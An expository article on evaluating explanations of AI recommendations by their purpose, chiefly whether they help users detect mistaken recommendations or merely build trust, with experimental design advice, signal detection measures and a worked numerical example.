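# Evaluating explanations of AI recommendations by their purpose: detecting mistakes versus building trust

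## What explanations of AI recommendations are for

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems recommend diagnoses, loan decisions and films. Many of them attach an explanation, which gives the user a reason for the recommendation or grounds for doubting it. The user then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds these explanations, also have to evaluate them. Whether an explanation is good depends on its purpose, meaning the effect it should have on the user.

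Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, works on natural language generation (NLG), the writing of text by software. His paper *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (2019) gives the example of a medical system that has access only to the patient's record and advises a doctor who can also see the patient. His blog post *NLG and Explainable AI* (2019) contains the sort of explanation such a system might give, about two invented diseases. The blood tests fit both Reditis and Greenitis, but Greenitis usually causes a high temperature and the data show no high temperature, so Reditis is the more likely diagnosis.

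If the patient clearly has a fever, the doctor can see which step of the argument has failed and reject the diagnosis. This explanation is good for catching mistakes because the doctor can check one of its premises at the bedside.

Suppose instead that the hospital bought the system because it outperforms the staff, but the doctors ignore its advice. The hospital wants to know whether the explanation gets doctors to take that advice seriously. A short causal story may well do that, whether or not anyone took the patient's temperature.

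The engineer who built the model worries instead that it might treat a missing temperature reading as a normal one. The explanation is useless for checking this, because "no high temperature" could describe either case. A list of the input values would answer the question, but few doctors would want to read one on a ward round.

### The forms explanations take

The Reditis text is a written reason, one of several common forms. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, sort twelve forms into features, examples, rules and supplementary information. Written reasons cut across that sorting, because a sentence can report a feature, an example or a rule. With the medical system as the illustration, the forms a reader will meet most often are these:

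- Highlighted features mark the parts of the input that weighed most in the recommendation, such as one blood value in the record.
- Similar examples show earlier patients who resemble this one, with their diagnoses. A counterfactual example shows what would have to differ for the system to recommend something else.
- Rules state a condition and a result: if this blood value is high and there is no fever, then Reditis.
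- Written reasons put the case in ordinary sentences. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, call natural language the most common way of presenting explanations.

The supplementary information in EUCA includes the data behind the model and the model's performance. This information is an explanation only in a broad sense, but it can give a user reason to accept or doubt a recommendation.

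None of these forms guarantees that the explanation describes what the system did. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, distinguish an honest account of how a system selects its recommendations from a justification, a plausible reason that may have no connection with the algorithm. They write that providers often choose justifications because the algorithm is too complex to describe or the provider wants to protect it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes what produced the recommendation. An unfaithful explanation is useless to an engineer looking for a fault, but a doctor might still find some use for it if it happens to mention a fact that the patient's appearance contradicts.

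### Reiter's argument

In natural language generation, researchers assume that every text has a communicative goal, such as helping someone make a decision, and they judge the text by whether it achieves that goal. Reiter applies this principle to explanations of AI. His example is a 1993 report that human experts wrote for a company deciding whether to drill an oil well, on the chance of water or gas near the proposed site. A small amount of water would not have changed the company's decision, so its presence would not have made the report wrong for that purpose, though a reader making a different decision might have called the same report false.

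He names three purposes that explanations of AI have in practice, and says that the list is far from complete.

The first purpose is to help developers debug models. His example is LIME, a popular explanation method that its inventors presented largely as a way for developers to choose between models and improve them by changing the input features.

Another purpose of explanations is to help users detect mistakes, which he calls scrutability. Scrutability matters most when the user has information the system lacks, as a doctor at the bedside does.

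The remaining purpose he gives for explanations is building trust. He reasons that AI systems in medicine and engineering mostly advise professionals, who are legally and morally liable if they accept the advice and something goes wrong. People in that position will not use a system they do not trust.

Each purpose needs its own test, and Reiter's post describes two. To test scrutability, the experimenter gives people recommendations with explanations and measures how well they detect the mistaken ones. To test trust, the experimenter asks users how much they trust the system or, "better but much harder", measures how the explanations affect long-term use. In the paper, Reiter leaves open whether users' own estimates could replace a test of scrutability. He gives no test for debugging, but an analogous one would count the faults developers find.

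The scrutability test requires knowing which recommendations are wrong, so it checks the explanation against the facts of the cases. For the trust test, an experimenter can ask people about their confidence, or count how often they come back, without finding out whether the system gives good advice. The post does not dwell on this difference.

Liability explains why a hospital would want its doctors to trust the system, but a doctor who will be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis has at least as strong a reason to want an explanation that exposes the error before anyone acts on it.

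Purpose affects what an explanation should contain as well as how to test it. Reiter once helped colleagues evaluate a system that classified leaves and explained its classifications. They showed the explanations to a professor of ecology, who struggled with some of them because the system used features that botanists do not use. The engineer who built the model would have understood those explanations.

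A second example in Reiter's paper is a calculator for lung cancer risk. The most accurate explanation lists the inputs for a patient called John (a white man of 67, a pack a day for 50 years, no family history, a high school education) and the result, a 6% chance of lung cancer within six years. Reiter thinks people would better understand a narrative saying that John's 50 years of heavy smoking put him at risk even though his family has no history of the disease. He concedes that the narrative describes the model less accurately, because the model does not sort its inputs into good and bad. The narrative also omits the 6% figure, so readers cannot compare it with their own judgement, which is a real loss if the purpose is to catch mistakes.

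Missing data raise the same issue. If John does not know his family history, many models will still produce a number, but it will be less reliable. Reiter wants the explanation to flag this so that the user can take it into account.

Some machine learning researchers have reached the same position. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) objects that evaluation has concentrated on soundness, which is a property of the explanation alone. It treats an explanation as only a step towards a further goal, such as helping a developer find a bug or making a doctor willing to use a model to diagnose cancer. On this view, some of the evaluation has to involve people.

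If an explanation's purpose determines how it should be tested, researchers need to state that purpose, but often they don't. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support*, found that most of the studies they analysed did not explicitly state what their explanations were for.

An explanation may also have more than one purpose, because the party that supplies it and the party that reads it can want different things. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) describes this for apps that ask about symptoms and then advise whether to seek care. The explanation is meant to create enough trust for people to follow the advice, which reduces the load on the health system, while the patient wants to know what is causing the symptoms. Jin and colleagues give a milder case with an AI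 system that estimates house prices. A seller may use the explanation to raise the value of the property, while an estate agent may want to know why the estimate differs from their own.

### Seven aims and how to measure them

The most widely used list of purposes comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or products to users. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff drew it up. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), they define seven aims and say that an evaluation must state which aim it investigates and use a metric that suits that aim. The definitions below are theirs, while the measurements come from several works.

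| Aim | Definition | Measurement that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | Test users' understanding of the system with questions that have right answers |
| Scrutability | Allow users to tell the system it is wrong | Observe whether users can find and change what the system believes about them |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | Ask users how much they trust it, or measure long-term use |
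| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Compare users' ratings of an item before and after they try it |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | Count how often users click on or accept what the system recommends |
| Efficiency | Help users make decisions faster | Time the decision |
| Satisfaction | Increase the ease of use or enjoyment | Ask users how easy or enjoyable they found the system |

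Tintarev and Masthoff measure effectiveness with a procedure that Bilgic and Mooney proposed in 2005. The user rates an item after reading only the explanation, tries the item, and rates it again. The second rating is then subtracted from the first. If someone gives a film four stars after reading the explanation and two after watching it, the difference is +2, which means the explanation oversold the film. A difference of −2 means the explanation undersold it and might have put the person off something enjoyable. The best result is zero, even for films the person dislikes, because an accurate explanation also helps people avoid those films.

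People easily mistake persuasiveness for effectiveness because measuring persuasiveness does not require a second rating. A count of accepted recommendations shows that the explanation persuaded people to accept, but not whether they were glad afterwards. Tintarev and Masthoff make an exception for a system by Guy and colleagues that recommended people to add to a social network. Its users already knew the people, so their acceptance could count as an informed judgment.

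The test of transparency follows *Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Recommender Systems* (Hulstijn, Tchappi and colleagues, 2023), which compares it to an exam question about whether the user's picture of the system matches reality. A user can pass that exam and still choose badly, or choose well without passing it. For example, "It is a funny comedy" may be all someone needs to pick a film, even when the sentence omits the system's actual reason for choosing it, which was that people with similar tastes had liked it.

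Transparency was the most common purpose in the literature that Nunes and Jannach reviewed, followed by effectiveness. Some of those studies sought transparency because the researchers expected it to lead to trust. The list of seven aims is still in use, with some additions. *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021) also counts education and debugging among the goals in the literature. Because the aims can conflict, Tintarev and Masthoff want designers to choose the main ones before they build anything.

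### Two senses of scrutability

In the table, scrutability means that users can tell the system it is wrong, but Reiter uses the word to mean that users notice that the system is wrong.

The sense in the table goes back to work on user models, the assumptions about each user that a personalised system stores. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Judy Kay (2001) imagines a reader called Jane who opens Mynews, an electronic newspaper that selects stories to suit her, and wonders why it has picked one about a Flipper film. Kay argues that Jane should be able to look at the model and find out why. Perhaps she rated several films about animals highly, or ordered some from an online service that passed the information on. Kay's strongest reason is that users should feel in control. She also cites the 1995 European data protection directive, which required companies to give people the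 data about them in an intelligible form.

Balog and colleagues built a film recommender along these lines. It averages a user's ratings of all the films that carry a given tag, subtracts a neutral rating, and treats the result as an estimate of how much the user likes that tag. It then turns these estimates into sentences, such as one saying that the user does not like adventure films unless they are also thrillers. A user who disagrees with a sentence can correct it, and the system then overwrites the estimate or drops the tag. In an ordinary recommender, the user would have to change many old ratings to get the same effect.

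Evaluations in this tradition check whether people can operate the controls. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* (2003), from the University of Sydney, reports on an evaluation of a teaching system that adapted its material to each student. Participants could generally understand the adaptation and change their user model to steer it. The term "scrutability" is still used in this sense. Jeromela (2022), in *Scrutability of Intelligent Personal Assistants*, defines it as the user's ability to study and modify the models behind a personal assistant.

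Letting users inspect a system can be separated from letting them control it. *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2012) tested each one on 267 Facebook users, with a system that recommended bands based on their friends' likes. Some participants saw only a list of bands, while others saw a graph that linked each band to the friends and likes behind it. In both groups, some could first adjust how much weight their friends or their own likes carried. The graph and the controls each improved how well participants said they understood the system. But the study included no wrong recommendations for them to catch, and it is hard to say what would count as a wrong band recommendation.

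That difficulty probably explains how one word came to have two meanings. *Exploring the role of local and global explanations in recommender systems* points out that, unlike with most AI systems, nobody can objectively judge a recommender's output correct or incorrect. If Jane dislikes a recommended story, only the system's picture of her can be wrong, and she is the authority on that. Whether a diagnosis is correct, however, doesn't depend on the doctor's preferences. The doctor needs to notice when it is wrong, and noticing is enough to protect the patient even if the doctor has no way to correct the system.

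*Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, defines scrutability in yet another way, as whether explanations correspond exactly to the recommendation results, and treats it as mainly serving model designers. This meaning is closer to faithfulness. From here on, unless noted otherwise, scrutability means what Reiter uses it to mean, which is how well an explanation lets users detect mistaken recommendations.

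### Trust, reliance and whether the system deserves them

Trust is a user's confidence in a system, and people can trust a bad system as easily as a good one. Hulstijn and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the trusted party. For trust between people, they adopt a model by Mayer and colleagues in which trustworthiness consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. Users can misjudge these qualities, so they can trust too much or too little.

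Reliance is whether the user accepts or rejects a recommendation. It often follows trust, but not always. A tired doctor may accept the advice of a system she has doubts about, and a doctor who trusts the system may overrule it because her patient has a fever. Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones.

An evaluator has to look at correct and wrong recommendations separately. *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, a 2023 lecture by Tintarev, gives an example under the heading of "too much" trust: people were right 94% of the time when the system was right, and wrong 75% of the time when it was wrong. An evaluator who counted only how often people agreed with the system would have concluded that it was well accepted, and missed that people failed to catch most of its mistakes. People might have made some of the same errors without the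 AI, since cases the system gets wrong may also be hard for people. Only a comparison group working alone could show how many.

Whether trust helps therefore depends on how accurate the system is. Someone who accepts every recommendation is right as often as the system is. A doctor working alone might diagnose 85 out of 100 patients correctly. If an explanation persuades her to always follow a system that is right in 95 cases, ten more patients get the correct diagnosis, but if the system is right in only 70, fifteen fewer do. She could give the same answers to a trust questionnaire in both cases.

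Explanations can also raise trust in ways that have little to do with accuracy. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of social science research on explanation, suggests that a simpler explanation that people understand and accept may increase trust more than one that is more likely to be true. A designer who aimed only for trust would have to count it as a success if an explanation convinced people to use self-driving cars that were no safer than before, a possibility that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* raises.

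A trust questionnaire can also record a useful explanation as a failure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that an explanation that makes a system more transparent will not necessarily increase trust, because it may reveal undesirable behaviour. If the behaviour is as bad as it looks, users are right to lose confidence in the system.

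## How to measure whether users detect mistaken recommendations

To run Reiter's test of scrutability, an experimenter must choose the cases, decide how many recommendations will be wrong, recruit and pay participants, and find something to compare their answers with. Each choice affects the result. Changing the share of wrong recommendations can reverse the ranking of two explanations, even if people respond to each explanation the same way as before.

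### Setting up the experiment

The experimenter needs cases whose right answers are known independently of the AI. In medicine, a biopsy might provide them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a collection of hotel reviews. Half were genuine, and paid online workers had written the other half to deceive, so there was little doubt about which were fake. The 200 participants classified reviews as genuine or fake with advice from a text classifier that was right 86% of the time. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier, highlighted using LIME.

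Right answers are harder to get in other fields. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Errors in the answer key also distort the test. If the key marks a bad recommendation as good, a user who rightly rejects it is scored as wrong.

A system that is right 86% of the time makes about two mistakes in 16 cases, which is too few to show much about how well any one participant detects mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues therefore gave each participant eight reviews that the classifier had got right and eight that it had got wrong. At the natural error rate, each participant would have had to read about 57 reviews to see eight mistakes.

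Because of the extra mistakes, accuracy in such an experiment no longer matches accuracy in use. Suppose participants accept 90% of the correct recommendations and 60% of the mistaken ones. If half the recommendations are mistaken, participants reach the right answer in 65% of cases. If they behaved the same way with a system that is right 86% of the time, they would reach it in 83%. An experimenter can correct for this afterwards by weighting the correct and mistaken cases by how often each occurs in real use.

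Weighting works only if people behave the same way when mistakes are rare, and they may not. Someone who finds half the recommendations dubious has good reason to check the next one, whereas a doctor whose system errs once a week will probably stop checking. An experiment in which half the recommendations are wrong is therefore likely to overstate how many mistakes people catch at work. Schemmer and colleagues limited what participants could learn about the classifier by withholding its accuracy and giving no feedback after the two training reviews. Repeating the experiment with the natural share of mistakes would be a better check, but it requires many more judgements.

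The mistakes should also be ones that the system really makes. Reversing correct outputs to create mistakes may produce absurd errors that anyone would catch, with explanations that do not fit them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice; 15 used an actual AI system and seven used a simulated one.

Schemmer and colleagues used only mistakes that the classifier had made, with equal numbers of fake reviews classified as genuine and genuine reviews classified as fake. If they had used only fake reviews that the classifier had missed, a participant who suspected every review would have seemed excellent at detecting mistakes. The researchers also point out that some errors follow a pattern, which people can learn to recognise, while others are random. No explanation can help people tell random errors from correct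 advice, so every explanation would look useless in an experiment full of such errors.

Next, the experimenter randomly assigns participants to at least three groups: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with an explanation. Comparing the two groups that receive recommendations shows the explanation's effect. The group without AI shows how many of the errors people would have made without a recommendation. Random assignment is necessary because people who choose to read explanations may already be more careful.

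Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, included all three groups in an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Two further groups could explore alternative interpretations, one with a recommendation and one without. The explanations came with cues about how uncertain the AI was, so any difference between the group that had explanations and the group that had only the recommendation could be due to those cues.

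A sham explanation can test whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on AI advice, including one by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which one condition showed a random heatmap over the text. If people accept as much advice with a random heatmap as with a real one, they are not using what the heatmap highlights.

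The experimenter must also decide whether participants answer on their own before they see the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies that had participants answer first and four that showed the advice from the start, with some studies counted in both groups. Experimenters ask first because a participant who accepts the advice may have reached the same answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when someone's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it.

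But answering first also changes how people behave. They have studied the case and committed to an answer, unlike a busy user who sees the recommendation immediately. Berger and colleagues found that when the AI disagreed with people's first answers, people mostly kept those answers, whether or not the AI was right. Such an experiment may therefore overstate how well people resist mistakes in practice. The alternative is to show the recommendation immediately and compare the results with those of the group without AI. This gives a fair average but cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

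Payment matters because online participants earn the most per hour by clicking "accept" and moving on. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision, a bonus of at most €1.92 for the 16 reviews. Accepting a mistake and rejecting correct advice therefore each cost participants 12 cents. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the standard result from decision research that how much evidence a person should require before acting depends on the payoffs. If missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, the experiment should deduct more for missing the cancer.

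Finally, participants should know what real users know. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the studies tested novices and two tested people with experience in the field or with AI. Schemmer and colleagues' participants classified only about 55% of the reviews correctly on their own, slightly better than chance, so they had little knowledge to check the highlighted words against.

Professionals are harder to recruit, but each one can judge many cases. One of Berger and colleagues' datasets contains 5,040 judgements of colonoscopy images by ten experts. Professionals also need the information they would have at work. If the experimenter gives the doctor in Reiter's example only the record that the system used, she cannot notice the fever, and the experiment will understate how much the explanation could help her at the bedside.

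### The four outcomes

Each judgement has one of four outcomes:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is correct | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is mistaken | Overreliance | Detected mistake |

The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct recommendations that users accept. The wrong acceptance rate is the share of mistaken recommendations that they accept. The error detection rate is one minus the wrong acceptance rate.

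An evaluation has to report both the error detection rate and the correct acceptance rate, because a user who rejects every recommendation scores 100% on the first, and a user who accepts every recommendation scores 100% on the second.

Rejecting a mistake also does not always lead to the right answer. It does when there are only two options, as with fake and genuine reviews, but a doctor who rightly rejects Reditis may still settle on another wrong diagnosis. The explanation has then helped her detect the mistake without helping the patient, so the experimenter should score the final diagnosis separately.

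### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

An explanation can lead users to accept more correct recommendations and also more mistaken ones. It is then hard to tell from the two acceptance rates whether users have become better at telling correct recommendations from mistaken ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates this ability from users' general tendency to accept recommendations.

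The theory starts from the idea that each recommendation leaves the user with an impression of how right it looks. Correct recommendations look more right on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, so some mistakes look better than some correct advice. The user accepts whatever looks right enough to pass a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average impressions of correct and mistaken recommendations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold:

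d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(wrong acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(wrong acceptance rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations. On a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The same difference in rates gives a larger difference in z near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 54% adds 0.10, while going from 95% to 99% adds 0.68, because few impressions lie near the ends of the curve and the threshold has to move further to take in the same share of them.

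To derive the formulas from the model, we set zero halfway between the two averages, so that correct recommendations average d′/2 and mistaken ones −d′/2, and assume that both sets of impressions have a standard deviation of 1. The user accepts any recommendation whose impression exceeds c. The z-value of the correct acceptance rate is therefore d′/2 − c, and that of the wrong acceptance rate is −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second z-value from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

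A d′ of zero means users accept mistaken advice at the same rate as correct advice. The value of c is negative when users tend to accept advice and positive when they tend to reject it. Berger and colleagues apply both measures to AI advice in this way, but only in cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI.

Benk and Miller use the same symbols for different things. They count a "hit" when someone spots a theme that is present in the words, whatever the AI recommended, so their c measures how much evidence people need before they say the theme is there. People who received recommendations with explanations needed less evidence than people without AI (c was lower by 0.34), although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was there, but their knowledge had no effect on c.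 The experiment is a good reason to look beyond accuracy, but it does not measure how readily people accepted mistaken advice.

The formulas fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens easily when each participant sees only a few mistakes. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this when measuring how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, a user who accepts none of 20 mistakes has a wrong acceptance rate of 0.5/21, or about 2%, and a z of −1.98.

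The model also assumes that impressions of correct and mistaken recommendations vary equally, which nobody can check from two rates. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes signal detection for explainable recommender systems and uses alternative measures, A′ and B″, that do not rely on the normal curve.

d′ also reflects everything else that helps users judge the recommendation, including their own expertise. An experienced doctor will reject many mistaken recommendations without reading the explanation. A high d′ is therefore evidence that the explanation helps only if it exceeds the d′ of a comparable group that saw the recommendation alone.

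### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct. One group of users sees no explanation, another sees explanation A, and a third sees explanation B. Accepting a mistake has a penalty of 5, and rejecting a correct recommendation has a penalty of 1.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 | 60 |
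| Mistaken recommendations accepted (of 20) | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Correct acceptance rate | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Wrong acceptance rate | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Judgement accuracy | 72% | 78% | 76% |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.36 | 1.52 |
| c | −0.55 | −1.46 | 0.08 |
| Total cost | 76 | 94 | 40 |

Judgement accuracy is the number of correct recommendations that users accepted plus the number of mistaken ones that they rejected. For the group that saw no explanation, this is 64 + 8, or 72 out of 100. For the same group, d′ is the z-score of the acceptance rate for correct recommendations minus the z-score of the rate for mistaken ones, so z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59.

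Users who see explanation A catch two of the 20 mistakes, compared with eight for users who see no explanation and 16 for users who see explanation B. A is therefore worse than no explanation for helping users detect mistakes. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy and acceptance would still choose A, because it scores highest on both.

Explanation A yields high accuracy because correct recommendations are common. Compared with users who see no explanation, users who see A accept 12 more correct recommendations and six more mistaken ones, a net gain of six right judgements. Users who see explanation B reject four more correct recommendations but catch eight more mistakes, a net gain of four.

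If the experimenter had made half the recommendations wrong and users had kept the same acceptance rates, accuracy would have been 60% without an explanation, 52.5% with A and 77.5% with B. This would have reversed the ranking of A and B. With these acceptance rates, A gives higher accuracy than B only if more than about 78% of the recommendations are correct. The values of d′ would be the same in both experiments.

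The costs are more informative to a hospital than accuracy, which counts an accepted mistake and a rejected correct recommendation as equally bad. With explanation A, the 18 accepted mistakes cost 90 and the four rejected correct recommendations cost 4, for a total of 94. The hospital would do better to reject every recommendation, which would cost 80.

The figure of 5 is arbitrary, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. B leads to less harm than A if accepting a mistake is more than about 1.14 times as harmful as rejecting a correct recommendation. A leads to less harm than no explanation only if accepting a mistake is less than twice as harmful as rejecting a correct recommendation.

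We can use the model to calculate how much it would help to tell A's users to be more sceptical. To minimise costs, users should accept a recommendation only if its impression is at least 1.25 times as likely to come from a correct recommendation as from a mistaken one. This threshold is the share of mistakes times their cost (0.2 × 5), divided by the same product for correct recommendations (0.8 × 1). The best c is the natural logarithm of 1.25 divided by d′, which is about 0.61 for A.

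If users of A moved their threshold to this point, the cost would fall from 94 to about 75, which is still nearly twice the cost with B. They would do so mostly by rejecting recommendations, including about two thirds of the correct ones. Being more sceptical would correct their readiness to accept recommendations, but it would not help them tell which ones are wrong.

The acceptable number of missed mistakes has to come from the field in which people use the system, so the hospital can't use these numbers alone to decide whether catching 16 mistakes out of 20 is good enough. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) examined fifteen surveys of how researchers evaluate explanations. They recommend comparing explanations by "appropriate trust", which they define as how well a user distinguishes correct from erroneous predictions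 and acts on the difference. None of the surveys gave a minimum value for it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to notice faults and resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring part of oversight as a signal detection task, which suggests that an experiment measuring d′ could provide evidence of whether overseers can do it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that training overseers or showing them confidence scores has had inconsistent benefits. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as assessing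 creditworthiness and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

### Measures that use the user's first answer

Schemmer and colleagues introduced another pair of measures in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) and developed them in their 2023 paper. They object that acceptance rates treat a doctor who would have made the wrong diagnosis anyway the same as one who gave up the right diagnosis because of the AI's mistaken recommendation. They consider this difference important, especially ethically. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to know what each person thought before seeing the advice.

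Their measures use only cases in which the user's first answer and the AI disagree:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) starts from cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the user switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) starts from cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the user keeps the first answer.

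A score of 1 on both measures would mean that users changed their minds exactly when they should. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach it, because nobody can recognise random errors.

Suppose a participant judges 16 reviews, and the AI is right about eight of them. She gets four of those eight wrong at first and switches to the AI's answer on one of those four, so her RAIR is 25%. Of the eight reviews that the AI gets wrong, she classifies four correctly at first and keeps her answer on three of those four, so her RSR is 75%. Each score is based on four judgements. If a participant knew all the answers from the start, her RAIR would be undefined, because she would never have been wrong when the AI was right.

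To calculate d′, the experimenter only needs to know whether each recommendation was correct and whether the user accepted it. RAIR and RSR also require users to give a first answer, which affects their behaviour as described above, and they need enough cases where that answer differs from the AI's. Their advantage is that they show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that first answers also let the experimenter calculate how well someone could have done by optimally combining their own judgement with the AI's.

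RAIR and RSR can be used to calculate d′. When users initially disagree with the AI, RAIR is the rate at which they accept correct advice, and one minus RSR is the rate at which they accept wrong advice. Without explanations, Schemmer and colleagues found a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, so people accepted correct advice only slightly more often than wrong advice (28.1%). A d′ close to zero would have shown this, but Schemmer and colleagues concluded from the high RSR that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves.

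An RSR of 71.9% means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they switched to correct advice only slightly more often. The d′ for these group averages is 0.04, so people barely distinguished wrong advice from correct advice. They kept their first answers about 70% of the time, whatever the AI advised.

With highlighted words, RAIR rose to 38.9% while RSR fell slightly to 69.5%, which gives a d′ of about 0.23, an improvement but still low. These calculations are rough because an average over many people can hide large differences between them, but they show that a high RSR alone does not prove that users can detect mistakes.

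RAIR and RSR also leave out every case in which the user and the AI initially made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because they see reaching the right answer from there as more a matter of collaboration than of reliance. This omission matters for scrutability. A doctor might suspect Reditis herself, see that the system agrees, read that it found no high temperature, and only then feel the patient's forehead and find it hot. The explanation would have exposed a mistake that she had made too, but only an acceptance rate that covers all cases would include it.

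*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several simpler measures of reliance, including the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right, so both come closer to measuring persuasiveness than scrutability.

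Researchers sometimes use one score that combines how often people follow correct advice with how often they override mistaken advice. That score can rise even if people detect no more mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance, but people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

### When detecting the mistake means correcting the system

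Recommendations of films, music and news often have no correct answer to check against, so an experimenter has to test scrutability in the older sense, with a task in which something about the system is wrong and the participant can correct it.

To test Kay's electronic newspaper, for example, an experimenter could plant a false belief in its profile of Jane, such as that she loves films about dolphins, and ask participants to stop the dolphin stories. The experimenter would record whether they found the belief, whether they changed it and how long they took. The experimenter would also need to check later stories, because a participant who removed every animal from the profile would stop the dolphin stories but also lose the stories about dogs that Jane enjoys. Comparing these participants with a group that had the same controls but no explanation would show whether the explanation helped.

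Czarkowski evaluated SASY, a holiday recommender, in 2006. Tintarev and Masthoff list three of their seven aims for that evaluation, but they caution that the systems in their list did not necessarily achieve the aims they were tested on.

Todd Kulesza and his co-authors treated correction as a form of debugging. They studied how well people understand a recommender, because people need some idea of how it works before they can decide what to change. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) summarises their earlier experiment, in which participants who came to understand a recommender better also controlled it better. However, a human instructor had explained the system to them, which left open whether automated explanations could do the same.

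Researchers built a music recommender for the 2013 study. It first found artists by looking at listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about features such as tempo and energy. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the system had chosen it.

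Participants received printed explanations that differed in soundness (how truthfully they described the system) and completeness (how much of it they described). The most sound version showed a sample of the real decision trees, while the least sound one replaced them with a single question about one feature. The most complete version added the system's certainty, an overview of the whole process and all 15 similar listeners. One group received explanations high in both qualities, another received explanations medium in both, and the other two groups received explanations high in one and low in the other.

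The researchers scored understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements each participant made from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. People with the fullest explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, and only they correctly described how the system selected songs. Most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overwhelm people.

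With 17 people in four groups, one or two unusual participants could have produced much of this pattern. The score also favours talkative people, since ten correct statements score higher than five. More importantly for scrutability, the participants explained recommendations but did not correct any. The earlier experiment makes it plausible that those who understood the recommender best would also have been best at fixing it, but only a correction task could confirm that.

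An experiment that measures whether users detect mistaken recommendations needs to give participants controls that change the recommendations. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and others in which people who had no direct control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in explanations of any kind. Participants who cannot change anything may ignore an explanation that they would read closely in a system they could correct.

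## When explanations help people catch mistakes

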